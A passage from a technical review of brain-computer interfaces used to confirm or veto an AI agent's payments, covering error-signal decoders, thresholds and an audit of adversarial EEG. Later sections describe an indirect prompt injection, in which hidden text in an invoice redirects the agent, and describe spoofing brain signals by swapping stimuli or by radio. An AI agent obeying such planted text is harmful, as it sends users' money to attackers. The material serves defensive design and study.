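Automatic recalibration raises a further problem because it relies on inferring what the user was aiming at. Normally the user has to stop and follow targets on the screen to provide labelled examples. Wilson and colleagues instead infer the targets from the cursor's path and, optionally, from clicks. Their software retrains the decoder on these targets, giving more weight to those it rates as more likely to be correct. In live tests, this kept one participant's cursor working for a month without a normal recalibration session.

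An occasional wrong guess about the target could matter much more for a check on intent than for cursor control. If the software treated every click on "Send" as deliberate, it would train the decoder on accidental payments as if they were real commands, and the decoder might learn to repeat the mistake. A safer method would exclude payments from automatic training unless the user had confirmed them in another way.

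Checking a new threshold also takes longer as the acceptable error rate falls. If a detector makes no false activations in three hours of idle wear, its true rate is probably below one an hour (95% confidence). Showing with the same confidence that it makes fewer than one a week would take three weeks without a false activation, at 16 hours of wear a day. A decoder that needed recalibrating every week or two would change before the test ended.

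## Undoing a wrong action with signals from inside the brain

An implanted interface keeps recording after it issues an unintended command. If the recording contains the user's reaction to the mistake, the interface could undo the action without a separate EEG cap or a "backspace" command. Paul Weger and colleagues built such an interface for a simple racing game. Their preprint, *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, appeared in November 2025, and *Nature Communications* published the accepted manuscript a year later.

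By then, researchers had been finding error responses inside the skull for more than a decade. Bernstein Center Freiburg (2013) announced that a program had used signals from the surface of the brain to detect errors within half a second while patients made a continuous movement. Wilson, Sarma and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control*, measured how brain activity at 70 to 100 cycles per second changed in three people when the brain-computer interface they were using made errors. The skull and scalp weaken activity this fast, so EEG picks up little of it.

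### A game with unwanted lane changes

*When a brain interface should undo a command*, in the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), describes a published experiment and is the source for the figures here. The participants were ten people with drug-resistant epilepsy whose doctors were monitoring them through electrodes inside the skull, in positions chosen for medical reasons. They controlled a car in a game by making real grasping movements, which the interface decoded from their brain activity. The car sometimes changed lanes when it shouldn't have, so the researchers trained a second decoder to distinguish these lane changes from the intended ones.

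The researchers left out the opposite mistake, where a player wanted to change lanes and nothing happened, because they could not reliably tell when it occurred. An undo function also could not have corrected it. A similar check on a payment agent would catch a transfer the user did not want, but not one the agent failed to make.

When the interface failed to follow the player's intention, fast activity appeared in the anterior insula (the front part of a region folded deep inside each side of the brain) and then spread to the prefrontal cortex. An earlier study, *Direct Recordings from Human Anterior Insula Reveal its Leading Role*, found a similar order when people made mistakes themselves. Epilepsy patients did a task in which they sometimes had to hold back a response at the last moment. After an error, activity in the anterior insula helped predict later activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal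 cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. This suggests that the first region influences the second, but does not prove it.

The insula also responded to movement feedback in the racing game. If players had usually grasped just before an intended lane change but not before an unwanted one, a decoder could distinguish the two partly by detecting the grasp. That would still be useful in the game, because the interface could check the command a second time. It would not help with an AI agent's mistakes, because a person reading about a payment on a screen makes no grasping movement, whether or not they wanted the payment. The patients could also move their hands, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who is paralysed.

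### From 93% accuracy to a live undo

The study's highest accuracy, 93% for the anterior insula, came from analysing the recordings after the games, with signal features combined by brain region. The researchers analysed 500 milliseconds of signal at a time and plotted each result at the middle of its window. A result plotted at 300 milliseconds after the lane change therefore uses signals up to 550 milliseconds, so a live system could not produce it before then. Picking the peak from many regions and moments also tends to overstate accuracy somewhat.

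For the live correction, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each player on the first second after a lane change. They set the threshold so that the decoders would rarely reverse a correct move. At that setting, the decoders caught about 75% of the wrong lane changes and flagged about 5% of the right ones. BCI, Decoded takes these rounded rates from a table for the two people who played with live correction, but does not specify whether the researchers measured them during live play.

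When the decoder detected an error, the car returned to its original lane. Results improved when the researchers pooled the two players' games, although one player benefited more than the other. Because only two people played, the results show that live correction can work, but not how often it would work for others.

The game's rules also made an automatic undo more useful. Players had roughly three to four seconds to react to an obstacle, and each lane change started a three-second lockout. If the lockout also stopped players from steering back, as the word suggests, they had little or no time to correct an unwanted lane change themselves. An automatic undo would be less useful in a game that let players change back immediately.

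### When undoing makes things worse

The benefit also depends on how often the interface was wrong to begin with. BCI, Decoded calculates this benefit for a simple case, where every action is either right or wrong and reversing it turns one into the other. The game fits this case quite well, because undoing an unwanted lane change puts the car where the player wanted it, while undoing an intended one may put it back in front of an obstacle.

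Let *p* again be the share of actions that are wrong, *t* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. After reversal, the wrong actions consist of the errors that the decoder missed and the right actions that it spoiled:

remaining errors = *p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Reversal helps if this is less than *p*. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*f* < *pt*, so the decoder has to fix more actions than it spoils. Rearranging gives:

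*p* > *f* / (*t* + *f*)

With a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the break-even point is an interface error rate of 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%. Suppose an interface gets 10% of its actions wrong. In 10,000 actions, the decoder fixes 750 of the 1,000 errors and wrongly undoes 450 of the 9,000 correct actions. That leaves 250 + 450 = 700 wrong actions, an error rate of 7%.

If the interface gets only 1% of 10,000 actions wrong, the decoder fixes 75 of the 100 errors but spoils 495 of the 9,900 right actions. Wrong actions rise from 100 to 520, or 5.2%. With this decoder, even a perfect interface would end up with 5% of its actions wrong.

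In the bank-transfer example at the start, a veto with these rates stopped the same 495 correct payments, but the user could still approve them. Automatic reversal turns each one into a new error, and the user may not notice that a payment, such as rent, was reversed.

| Wrong before the check | Wrong after automatic reversal | Wrong among commands executed under a veto | Commands the veto holds back |
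|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 0.27% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 19% |

*Calculated for a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.*

A veto has no such break-even point for accuracy. It multiplies the ratio of wrong to right commands by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), here about 0.26, so errors make up a smaller share of the executed commands whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. The drawback is that the user has to repeat or approve the commands counted in the last column of the table.

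The break-even rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncorrected wrong action does more harm than a right action undone by mistake, reversal can be worthwhile at a lower error rate. At a 1% error rate, the wrong action would have to do more than 6.6 times as much harm, the same ratio as for the veto. A payment to a fraudster might do that much more harm than rent that arrives a day late.

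A stricter threshold can also move the break-even point, since it changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Because the benefit depends on the interface's error rate, an undo function that helps a beginner could start to do harm as the interface improves. Designers would need to keep measuring that error rate and switch the function off once the rate is too low for the function to help.

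### Actions that can wait a second

The arithmetic holds only if the undo arrives in time. The decoder in the racing game needs a full second of brain activity after the lane change, and the system then has to process that signal and move the car. This is fast enough when the obstacle is three to four seconds away. But by then a message may already be on the recipient's phone, or money may be in another account. BCI, Decoded defines the deadline as the last moment when a reversal is still useful, which depends on the action rather than the brain.

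A designer can move that deadline with a provisional-execution window, a short period after the system accepts a command and before the command takes effect. Some email programs do this by holding a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send". For the bank transfer, the window could work as follows.

1. The agent submits the payment, and the screen shows "Paying 2,000 euros to your landlord" all at once, at a recorded moment.
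2. The bank reserves the money but doesn't release it for ten seconds.
3. The decoder analyses the first second or so after the text appears. If it finds an error response, the payment stays on hold and the agent asks what is wrong.
4. The user can cancel by other means at any point in the ten seconds. If nobody objects, the money leaves when they end.

Holding the payment turns the undo back into a veto, so the check can reduce wrong payments even when only 1% of payments are wrong. As with other vetoes, though, a loose electrode would let every payment through. Anything that depends on the payment also has to wait, because if the agent immediately emails the landlord that the rent is on its way, holding the money doesn't take back the email.

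The window has to be much longer than the brain response because people need time to read. A player sees at once that the car has changed lanes, but someone checking an account number may notice a wrong digit only after six seconds. Searching the whole window for an error response would catch some of these late reactions but also produce many more false alarms. The robot-arm decoder described earlier, which searched the EEG continuously, produced about four false alarms per minute of correct movement. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about half of all correct payments in a ten-second window. It would be better to limit the brain check to the moment when the details appear and have people use a "Cancel" command for later objections.

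### Slowing down instead of reversing

Other researchers have tried to detect errors sooner, using electrodes in the motor cortex that the interface already needs for decoding movement. In 2017, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues reported in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors* that they had done this in rhesus macaques that moved a cursor to targets with their brain activity. A decoder distinguished successful from failed trials with 96% accuracy shortly after they ended and 84% accuracy before they ended. Live versions of the system were designed either to undo a mistake or to prevent it by giving the monkey more time. Both methods are more likely to help when errors are common, and the researchers had chosen a difficult task that produced many.

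*Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups* (Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues, 2023) describes a later monkey experiment in which the movement was stopped whenever a decoder detected an error. This significantly improved one animal's ability to stop at the target.

In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) used a gentler correction with people who have spinal cord injuries. Participants moved a cursor by imagining movements. When a decoder detected an error, the interface reduced the cursor's speed to 30% so the user could see the mistake and steer back.

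A weaker response to an error does less harm when the decoder is wrong. Suppose a cursor moves at a constant speed and heads away from its target 1% of the time, and a decoder again catches 75% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct movement. Without a check, the cursor makes 98% as much progress as a perfect one. Slowing the flagged movements to 30% reduces this to about 95%, stopping them to 94%, and reversing them to 90%. All three start to help at the same error rate of 6.25%, but slowing does the least damage below it. (This ignores the user's own corrections.)

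In live tests with three men, the benefits varied. One, whose electrodes were nearly ten years old, improved on all six measures of performance and difficulty. Another, who completed only 37% of trials in sets without the correction, improved on three. The third, who already succeeded nearly every time, improved on two, taking a straighter path and finding the task easier. Gontier and colleagues found that the effect was greatest where control had been poorest, as the break-even rule would suggest.

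The tests covered only four to seven sessions per person, and the decoder needed recalibrating every day. The participants did not know that the researchers were testing error correction, but they could see the cursor behave differently, which may have influenced their ratings of the task's difficulty. A decoder trained on the simple cursor task did also help in two harder tasks, dragging an object with the cursor and holding a virtual robot arm still while a cup filled with ice.

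Changing the threshold gave the researchers little control over false alarms. The decoder's error probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold gave a similar accuracy. The decoder still made mistakes, so it must have made many of them with high confidence. An agent could not use such a score to decide whether to act or ask the user.

### Is the brain objecting, or losing control?

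The decoder's signal appeared before the cursor began to move away from the target. Gontier and colleagues included the 200 milliseconds before each error in the training examples, which made detection significantly faster without significantly reducing accuracy. They think the insula signal, apparently from Weger's study, is probably too slow for continuous control because detecting it required long windows of data recorded well after the error.

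In three of the four participants, brain activity just before an error resembled the activity during one. This early signal cannot be a reaction to seeing the error. Based on the resemblance, Gontier and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed that the cursor was about to go off course. However, the resemblance would also arise if a lapse in the brain's movement signals began before the error and then caused it. In support of this explanation, the recordings contained less information about the right direction of movement both before and during errors. The interface also smooths the recordings over several hundred milliseconds before calculating the cursor's movement from them, so part of the early signal could be a faulty command that has not yet reached the screen.

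The explanation matters much more for checking intent than for cursor control, where it is enough that the correction helps. If the decoder mostly detects poor movement signals, it can warn that an interface is about to misinterpret the user's intended movement, but it can't detect that an AI agent has filled in the wrong payment amount. The user's error response to seeing the payment on screen would be more useful in that case, even though it comes later.

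### Wrong words in a speech prosthesis

A speech prosthesis, which turns a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text, gives a clearer example of a reaction to displayed output. The user sees each decoded word and knows whether it is the one they meant. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2025) found that the firing of neurons in the speech motor cortex carried information about the prosthesis's errors. A decoder could use this information to identify the errors with up to 86% accuracy.

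How useful this would be again depends on how many words are wrong. Suppose the decoder correctly identifies 86% of wrong words and 86% of right ones. If a quarter of the words are wrong, it flags 320 of every 1,000 words as wrong, and about a third of those flags are mistaken. If only 5% are wrong, it flags 176, and about three-quarters of the flags are mistaken.

The prosthesis also can't correct a word just by undoing it, as the racing game does with a lane change. Deleting the word leaves a gap, and several replacements may be plausible. Underlining the word and offering alternatives would be safer, because after a false alarm the user would only have to glance at them.

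The brain activity might also help choose those alternatives. Hou and colleagues observed patterns that differed with the kind of mistake, such as whether the displayed word differed from the intended one in sound or in meaning. If a user tries to say "fifteen" and the screen shows "fifty", a decoder that recognised the kind of mistake could suggest similar-sounding numbers.

Text on a screen is easy to change until someone acts on it. The correction may come too late if the payment agent starts work as soon as "Send fifty euros" appears, but even a slow error signal has time to be useful if the agent waits until the user has finished and submitted the whole instruction.

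## Setting the threshold: a robot monitor and an audit of brain-commanded AI agents

A system that waits before acting still needs a rule for when to go ahead, so someone has to decide how high the decoder's score must be.

### Six tests before the robot moves

*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes GUARDIAN, a monitor that sits between a motor-imagery decoder and a robot. The user imagines moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue to make the robot grasp, release, move or rotate. The decoder gives each of the four commands a probability, and the monitor then runs six tests.

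Three of the monitor's six tests concern the signal: how evenly the decoder has spread its probabilities, whether the EEG contains a lot of the fast activity typical of muscles, and whether the leading command has kept changing over the last ten readings, which span a tenth of a second. The other three concern the plan: whether the robot can reach the object, whether its position is safe, and whether the next step can follow from its current state. If any test fails, the robot stays still.

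The plan tests work even when the decoder is badly wrong, but they catch only impossible or unsafe commands. They would stop the robot from releasing a cup it isn't holding, but not from releasing one the user wanted it to keep. Similar tests on a bank transfer would confirm that the account exists and holds enough money, but they would not catch a payment to the wrong landlord.

### Measuring overconfidence

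A decoder's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an interface could act only when the decoder's confidence reaches, for example, 80%. That rule is useful only if the decoder is well calibrated.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

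ECE = sum over bins of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of predictions in the bin and *N* is the total number. Suppose a decoder makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 90%, but only 42 (70%) are right. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, and 24 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

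A low ECE does not make a decoder useful. If four movements are equally common, a decoder that gives each of them a 25% probability every time has an ECE of zero but provides no information about which one the user wants. High accuracy is not enough either. Davis (2026) points out in *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* that measures of how well a decoder separates the classes don't measure calibration, and that decoders can become overconfident when the signals change.

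A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the decoder's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Kim and Parker Jones found that temperature scaling reduced their decoders' ECE by about 30%. It doesn't change which label has the highest score, so it cannot make a decoder more accurate.

### What a 97% safety rate means

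Kim and Parker Jones tested the monitor on public recordings of nine people (5,184 trials over two days), not on people controlling a robot. They paired it with four decoders, whose accuracy was 51% to 59% on the development data but fell to 27% to 46% on the test data, where guessing would give 25%.

| Decoder | Accuracy | ECE | Reported "safety rate" | Trials halted | Wrong share of executed movements* |
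|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet (small neural network) | 46% | 0.22 | 94.2% | 52.3% | 7.9% |
| Riemannian (compares how channels vary together) | 30% | 0.41 | 95.8% | 68.1% | 9.6% |
| Lightweight neural network | 28% | 0.32 | 96.3% | 70.4% | 9.0% |
| RealIntent (hand-chosen signal features) | 27% | 0.29 | 97.0% | 71.2% | 8.3% |

*Calculated from the other columns, assuming that all the rates refer to the same trials.*

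The "safety rate" is the share of trials in which the monitor correctly halted a wrong command or allowed a right one, not the share of movements that were right. A monitor that halted every trial would never let the robot move, yet it would have a safety rate of 73% with the RealIntent decoder, because that decoder is wrong 73% of the time.

For EEGNet, 1,000 trials would include 540 wrong commands and 460 right ones. The reported rates imply that the monitor halts 523 commands and lets 477 through. About 38 of those are wrong, so about one executed movement in 13 is not what the user intended. RealIntent has the highest safety rate, but a slightly larger share of its executed movements are wrong than with EEGNet. The robot also carries out only about 26% of the commands its users give, which is not safe in any ordinary sense for someone who depends on it to eat or drink.

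Even these figures may overstate how well the monitor works. They imply that it caught 93% of EEGNet's errors while halting only 4% or 5% of its correct commands, far better than the error-response vetoes in earlier sections. But none of the six tests measures the user's reaction, and the decoder's confidence is a very poor guide to whether it is right. EEGNet was right 57% of the time when its average confidence was 17%, and 51% of the time when it was 93%. The Riemannian decoder was right 35% of the time when its average confidence was 94%.

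When Kim and Parker Jones used a confidence threshold alone, the best safety rates were 57% to 70%. Halting trials at random, as often as the full monitor did, would give 50% to 60%. They report that removing the test of how evenly the probabilities are spread lowers the full monitor's rate by 7 to 12 percentage points, and that removing any other test lowers it by less. They don't explain how tests for muscle activity, flickering labels and impossible plans could identify the remaining errors so precisely. They also don't explain why the safety rate was only 36.5% in a separate test with clean signals, or why it rose to 98.1% once they added noise.

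The published settings also conflict with the reported results. Before testing the spread, the monitor blends the decoder's probabilities with an even split of 25% per command, and for the Riemannian decoder it weights the two equally. Even if that decoder were completely certain of one command, the blend would be 62.5% for that command and 12.5% for each of the others. The monitor measures spread as normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (one command is certain) to 1 (all are equally likely). This blend has an entropy of 0.77, which is above the limit of 0.75, so the robot could never move with these settings. Yet the paper reports that the monitor halted only 68.1% of trials. The reported safety rates therefore need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

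Higher accuracy is also possible. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) used the same recordings to train three decoders on one day's session and test them on the other's. They reached 59% to 62%, with a version of EEGNet at 59%. Suurmeijer and colleagues reached 57% to 72% with six decoders in an easier test that split each person's recordings into training and test sets.

Suurmeijer and colleagues also show that a confidence threshold can improve accuracy when a decoder's confidence is informative. One decoder had an accuracy of just under 60% across all trials. When they discarded the 70% of trials in which it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest was above 80%. Even then, up to one in five of the remaining commands was wrong, and the user would have to repeat most commands several times.

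### Setting a threshold by rank

A designer can measure the decoder's scores on wrong commands and set the threshold above nearly all of them, rather than trusting the decoder's percentages. This is the idea behind split-conformal calibration, which is part of a family of methods called conformal prediction. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered these methods in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The methods usually produce a set of plausible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, but a confirmation check needs only a yes or a no.

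Suppose the user of a payment agent confirms a transfer by imagining moving their right hand and rejects it by imagining moving their left. The designer proceeds as follows.

1. Train the decoder on one set of recordings.
2. Take a second set that played no part in the training, and keep only the recordings in which the person imagined the left hand. For each, note the score that the decoder gives to the wrong label, "right".
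3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. If there are *m* of them and the target false-accept rate is *α*, the threshold is the score at rank (1 − *α*)(*m* + 1), rounded up.
4. Accept a confirmation only if "right" is the decoder's preferred label and its score is at least as high as the threshold.

With 99 wrong-label scores and a target of 5%, the rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95. Say the 95th score is 0.81. A new left-hand recording is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions around the 99 old scores: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Five of those positions are above the 95th score, so the chance that the new recording passes the threshold is 5%. (This ignores ties.)

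For a target of 1%, the rank is 99, so the threshold is the highest wrong-label score, say 0.94. A genuine confirmation that scores 0.88 would pass at the 5% target but fail at the 1% target. A target of 0.5% would require a 100th score, but there are only 99, so the check would have to reject everything until the designer had collected at least 199 scores.

The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 0.81 doesn't have to mean an 81% probability, and the method works even if the decoder is overconfident or inaccurate. *eCP* (2026) notes that the choice of score affects how informative the results are but not whether the guarantee holds. A decoder that produced random scores could satisfy the 5% target, but it would also accept at most 5% of the user's genuine confirmations.

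The 5% is also an average over many possible sets of calibration recordings. With only 99 scores, the 95th can be too low or too high by chance, so the true false-accept rate of a particular interface would typically lie between about 2% and 10%. With 999 scores, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

### An audit with left and right hands

*Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, preprint, June 2026) applied this method to AI agents that act on decoded EEG. The audit used 5,400 recorded events from 60 people who had moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. Each decoded label was a command for the agent to move a cursor left or right, a stand-in action with no effect outside the test. The audit used only existing recordings, so nobody wore a headset or used an agent during it.

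Tai first examined the safeguard of acting only when two decoders agree. The two decoders had accuracies of 77.9% and 78.8% and disagreed on 17.4% of the events. Because there were only two possible labels, they disagreed whenever exactly one of them was wrong. Both were therefore wrong on about 13% of events, compared with less than 5% if their mistakes had been independent. So even without an attack, about 16% of the commands the decoders agreed on would be wrong, compared with 22% for the first decoder alone.

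Against an attack, agreement did not help at all. Tai altered recordings so that both decoders would report the opposite hand, and the agent then carried out the unauthorised action in 100% of cases. The chance of such an action is a product of three terms:

chance = P(first decoder is fooled) × P(second is fooled, given that the first is) × P(the agent acts without a further check)

The middle term cannot be estimated from how often the decoders agree on ordinary recordings. Even if each decoder resists half of all attacks, the agent could act on anywhere from none to half of them, depending on how many attacks fool both decoders.

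A separate confirmation changes the last term. In Tai's version, the agent acted only if a third decoder found the same command in a second, unaltered recording of the same person making the movement they had originally intended. If the person had meant "left" and the altered signal was decoded as "right", the action went ahead only when the third decoder also mistook the unaltered "left" for "right".

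This reduced unauthorised actions from 100% to 17.8% with a false-accept target of 5%, but only 57.3% of intended commands passed. With a target of 1%, unauthorised actions fell to 9.1% and only 45.8% of intended commands passed.

(Some of the preprint's results give a rate of 0% for "confirmation". In those tests the confirmation rule had access to the correct label, so they show what a perfect check would do and not what an EEG check achieved.)

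### Why 5% became 17.8%

Tai attributes the missed targets to reused data. In the first experiment, the third decoder had trained on the recordings later used to set its threshold. A decoder partly memorises its training examples, so it gives unusually low scores to their wrong labels. A threshold based on those scores is too low for new recordings, where the decoder scores wrong labels higher. On the calibration recordings, the false-accept rates were just under 5%, as intended, and the decoder accepted about 89% of the right commands, but both figures were worse on new recordings.

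Tai then trained the decoder on one set of recordings and set the threshold on another. The table compares the two methods, with 800 attacked cases per row.

| Data for the threshold | Target | Unauthorised actions carried out | Intended commands passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also used for training | 5% | 17.8% | 57.3% |
| Also used for training | 1% | 9.1% | 45.8% |
| Kept separate | 10% | 11.9% | 45.2% |
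| Kept separate | 5% | 5.3% | 33.5% |
| Kept separate | 1% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Kept separate | 0.5% | 0% | 6.0% |

With separate data, the measured rates are close to their targets. The 5.3% rate has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9% to 7.0%, so it is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The 11.9% rate is slightly higher than chance would easily explain, but another decoder that Tai tried had a rate of 9.8%.

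The preprint is inconsistent about how much the reuse mattered. Its comparison at a 5% target gives false-accept rates of 9.1% for reused data and 5.3% for separate data. But the original experiment reports the same 9.1%, with an identical confidence interval, at the 1% target, and 17.8% at the 5% target. The comparison may therefore use the wrong figure. If so, reusing the data more than tripled the false-accept rate. The abstract also reports that 15% of intended commands pass at the 0.5% target, whereas the detailed results give 6% at that target and 15% at the 1% target.

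Reusing the data did not make the decoder much worse. In both the second and third rows of the table, around 10% of unauthorised actions were carried out and around 45% of intended commands passed. But a designer who reused the data would believe the false-accept rate was 1%, while one who did not would expect 10%. A bank that relied on the 1% figure to decide how large a payment to allow could lose a lot of money.

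### The cost of a strict threshold

At the 5% target with separate data, two out of three intended commands fail. A confirmation check with these error rates would let through about 5 of the 100 wrong payments among the 10,000 in the first section. It would also let through about 3,317 right ones and hold back the other 6,583 that the user wanted. The veto in that section let through 25 wrong payments but stopped only 495 right ones. Compared with the veto, the confirmation check causes about 300 more needless holds for each additional wrong payment it stops.

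Users would try again after a failure, and at a pass rate of 33.5% they would need about three attempts on average. But the target applies to a single attempt. If an agent repeats a rejected request and each attempt is independent, a false-accept rate of 5.3% per attempt becomes a 15% chance that the wrong action is accepted within three. A payment interface should limit the number of attempts and then switch to another method of confirmation.

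A larger neural network did not improve the trade-off. Tai tried four sizes of one design, from 554 to 4,258 adjustable values, and each let through between 36% and 39% of intended commands. Performance may have been limited by the training data, which had only about 480 events. More recordings or a different type of decoder might still do better.

### When the guarantee holds

The ranking argument assumes that a new wrong-label score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. This holds if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the recordings were made carries no information. If the user's signals drift upwards after calibration, new wrong-label scores will rank near the top too often, and more than 5% of them will pass.

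Tai's recordings test this condition only mildly. The false-accept rate was 5.3% when the confirmation came from the same person in the same session, 4.0% when it came from a different run on the same day, and 4.8% when it came from a different person. The dataset has no second day of recording, so no one had taken the headset off and put it back on. Drift over days or weeks can be severe, as the section on implanted interfaces described.

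Results from clinical EEG suggest that the problem is serious. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, used conformal methods to sort EEG recordings into six kinds of event, such as seizure-related patterns and eye movements. When the test patients were different from the calibration patients, all four methods included the right answer much less often than their target. Adapting the threshold to similar recordings did not solve this. The change of patients may not be the only cause, because the standard method also fell short when the researchers mixed all the patients together at random, which should have satisfied the condition. It included the right answer only 53% of the time, against a target of 80%.

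The guarantee also averages over people. Someone whose left-hand and right-hand signals look alike could have a false-accept rate far above 5% even if the group meets the target. That person is also more likely to need the check, because the first decoder will misread them more often. Setting the threshold on each user's own recordings would help, but a 1% target requires at least 99 wrong-label examples from that user, and a new set after every recalibration.

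The second condition is that no attacker can alter the confirmation channel. When Tai also allowed small alterations to the confirmation recording, the false-accept rate rose to 99.8% at the same threshold, because the altered scores no longer came from the same source as the calibration scores. A second decoder on the same headset would not satisfy this condition if an attacker could alter everything the headset sends. The confirmation would need its own protected path, such as a separate device.

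A formal guarantee can hold and still not protect the user. Bindra checked a different kind of guarantee, a mathematical limit on how much a decoder's output can change when its input changes slightly. The limit held for all nine people tested, but deliberately chosen changes to the input lowered the decoder's accuracy by 26 percentage points, because the output could move from the right label to a wrong one without exceeding the limit. Similarly, a false-accept rate of 5% for hand movements applies only to hand movements, not to everything that can go wrong between the user's decision and the bank.

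### The action on the screen and the action carried out

Suppose the user wants to pay the landlord and confirms with a brain signal. The agent then opens an email containing the invoice to get the payment details. Someone has hidden an instruction in the email to use a different account number, so the money goes to the wrong account even though the interface decoded the user's signal correctly. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats text from an outside source as an instruction.

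An EEG check cannot detect hidden text that redirects the agent, however good the decoder is, because the text changes what the agent does but not the user's brain activity. Tai proves that if the EEG has the same distribution with or without the hidden text, a monitor whose only input is the EEG must raise alarms equally often in both cases. In the tests, untrusted text redirected the agent every time, and the EEG monitors raised no additional alarms.

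Tai proposes tracking provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from. A rule that blocked actions requested only in untrusted text reduced redirected actions from 100% to 0%. The same pattern appeared when Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, chose the actions in place of a fixed program. But the test supplied a correct label for every piece of text, whereas a real agent would have to work out whether to trust, for example, an invoice sent from the landlord's hacked email account.

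For the same reason, Tai argues that the system's log must include more than the brain signal. The log entry "command decoded, confidence high, payment sent" would be the same whether the agent followed the user or the hidden text. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the source of the text and the action the agent chose. To investigate a manipulated signal, they would also need each decoder's output, the rule in force, and the confirmation score with its threshold.

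Provenance rules will miss some cases, so the user also needs to see the exact action before confirming it. For the bank transfer, the user should see the payee, the full account number and the amount after the agent has finished reading and filling in the details. A summary such as "Pay the rent" is not enough. If the agent writes the summary, the hidden text can change the payment without changing the summary, and the user would unknowingly confirm the wrong payment.

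To close that gap, a program outside the agent's control should build the display from the same instruction that the bank will receive. The approval should apply only to that instruction, so if the agent changes anything afterwards, even the payment date, the approval should lapse and the display should appear again. The user still has to notice a wrong account number, which is difficult when the number is long. A warning such as "You have never paid this account before" would probably help more than a better decoder.

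Tai's audit did not test this step. The people in the recordings were told which fist to move or imagine moving, and they saw no proposed action to approve. Tai describes the second recording as a stand-in for confirmation, not a measurement of consent. The pass rates measure how well a decoder separates left from right. People could use a deliberate hand signal to approve a displayed payment, but the error rate might differ when they have just read something that surprised or worried them.

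An ErrP would be a more direct reaction to the display, since seeing the wrong amount could trigger it. Tai's audit used no evoked responses, so it does not show what trade-off they would offer. The ranking method could in principle set a threshold for them too. To limit the share of errors that a veto misses, the designer would rank the decoder's scores for responses to known errors and place the threshold below nearly all of them. A limit of 5% would need at least 19 such responses, and a limit of 1% at least 99, none of them used to train the decoder. In the speller experiment described earlier, one participant's error decoder had only 84 error responses available for training.

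## Spoofed brain signals

The thresholds in the previous section came from recordings that nobody had tampered with. An attacker could try spoofing, which means making a decoder report a brain response that the user did not produce. In the bank transfer example, they might get past a confirmation check by forging a P300 to the wrong payee, or get past a veto by hiding the user's error response. The access they need depends on where they interfere between the screen and the decoder.

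### What the user sees

An attacker who controls the screen may not need to tamper with the EEG. A P300 decoder detects only that a strong brain response followed a flash at a certain moment, and another program keeps the list of which name flashed when. If malicious software swaps two names on that list, the user can attend to the landlord's name while the interface selects the fraudster's. The decoder will still report high confidence, and correctly, because the user did respond strongly to that flash.

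An attacker could also try to change the brain activity itself. The survey *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) describes "misleading stimuli attacks", which present crafted stimuli to alter the signals the brain generates. *Adversarial Stimuli* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2022) proposes a version for motor-imagery interfaces, in which changing what people perceive shifts their brain responses away from those the decoder can handle.

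The previous section recommended that a program outside the agent's control build the payment display. The same program should also choose the order of the flashes and keep the list.

### False signals by radio

EEG equipment measures voltages of a few millionths of a volt, and it can also pick up radio waves. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) transmitted radio signals that the equipment recorded as brain waves. The attacker had to be within radio range but needed no access to the data. The attack worked on a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headset. The false signals entered any character the researchers wanted on a virtual keyboard, crashed a drone and made a meditation app report a false meditative state.

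The public vulnerability record for the Muse 2 consumer headset rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10. According to the copy on Vulners, a vulnerability database, the app does not warn the user when it receives a strong radio signal that could make its report misleading.

The keyboard result is the most worrying for payments because one of the keys could be "Send". None of the three demonstrations tested an error check, so they do not show whether a radio signal could hide an ErrP.

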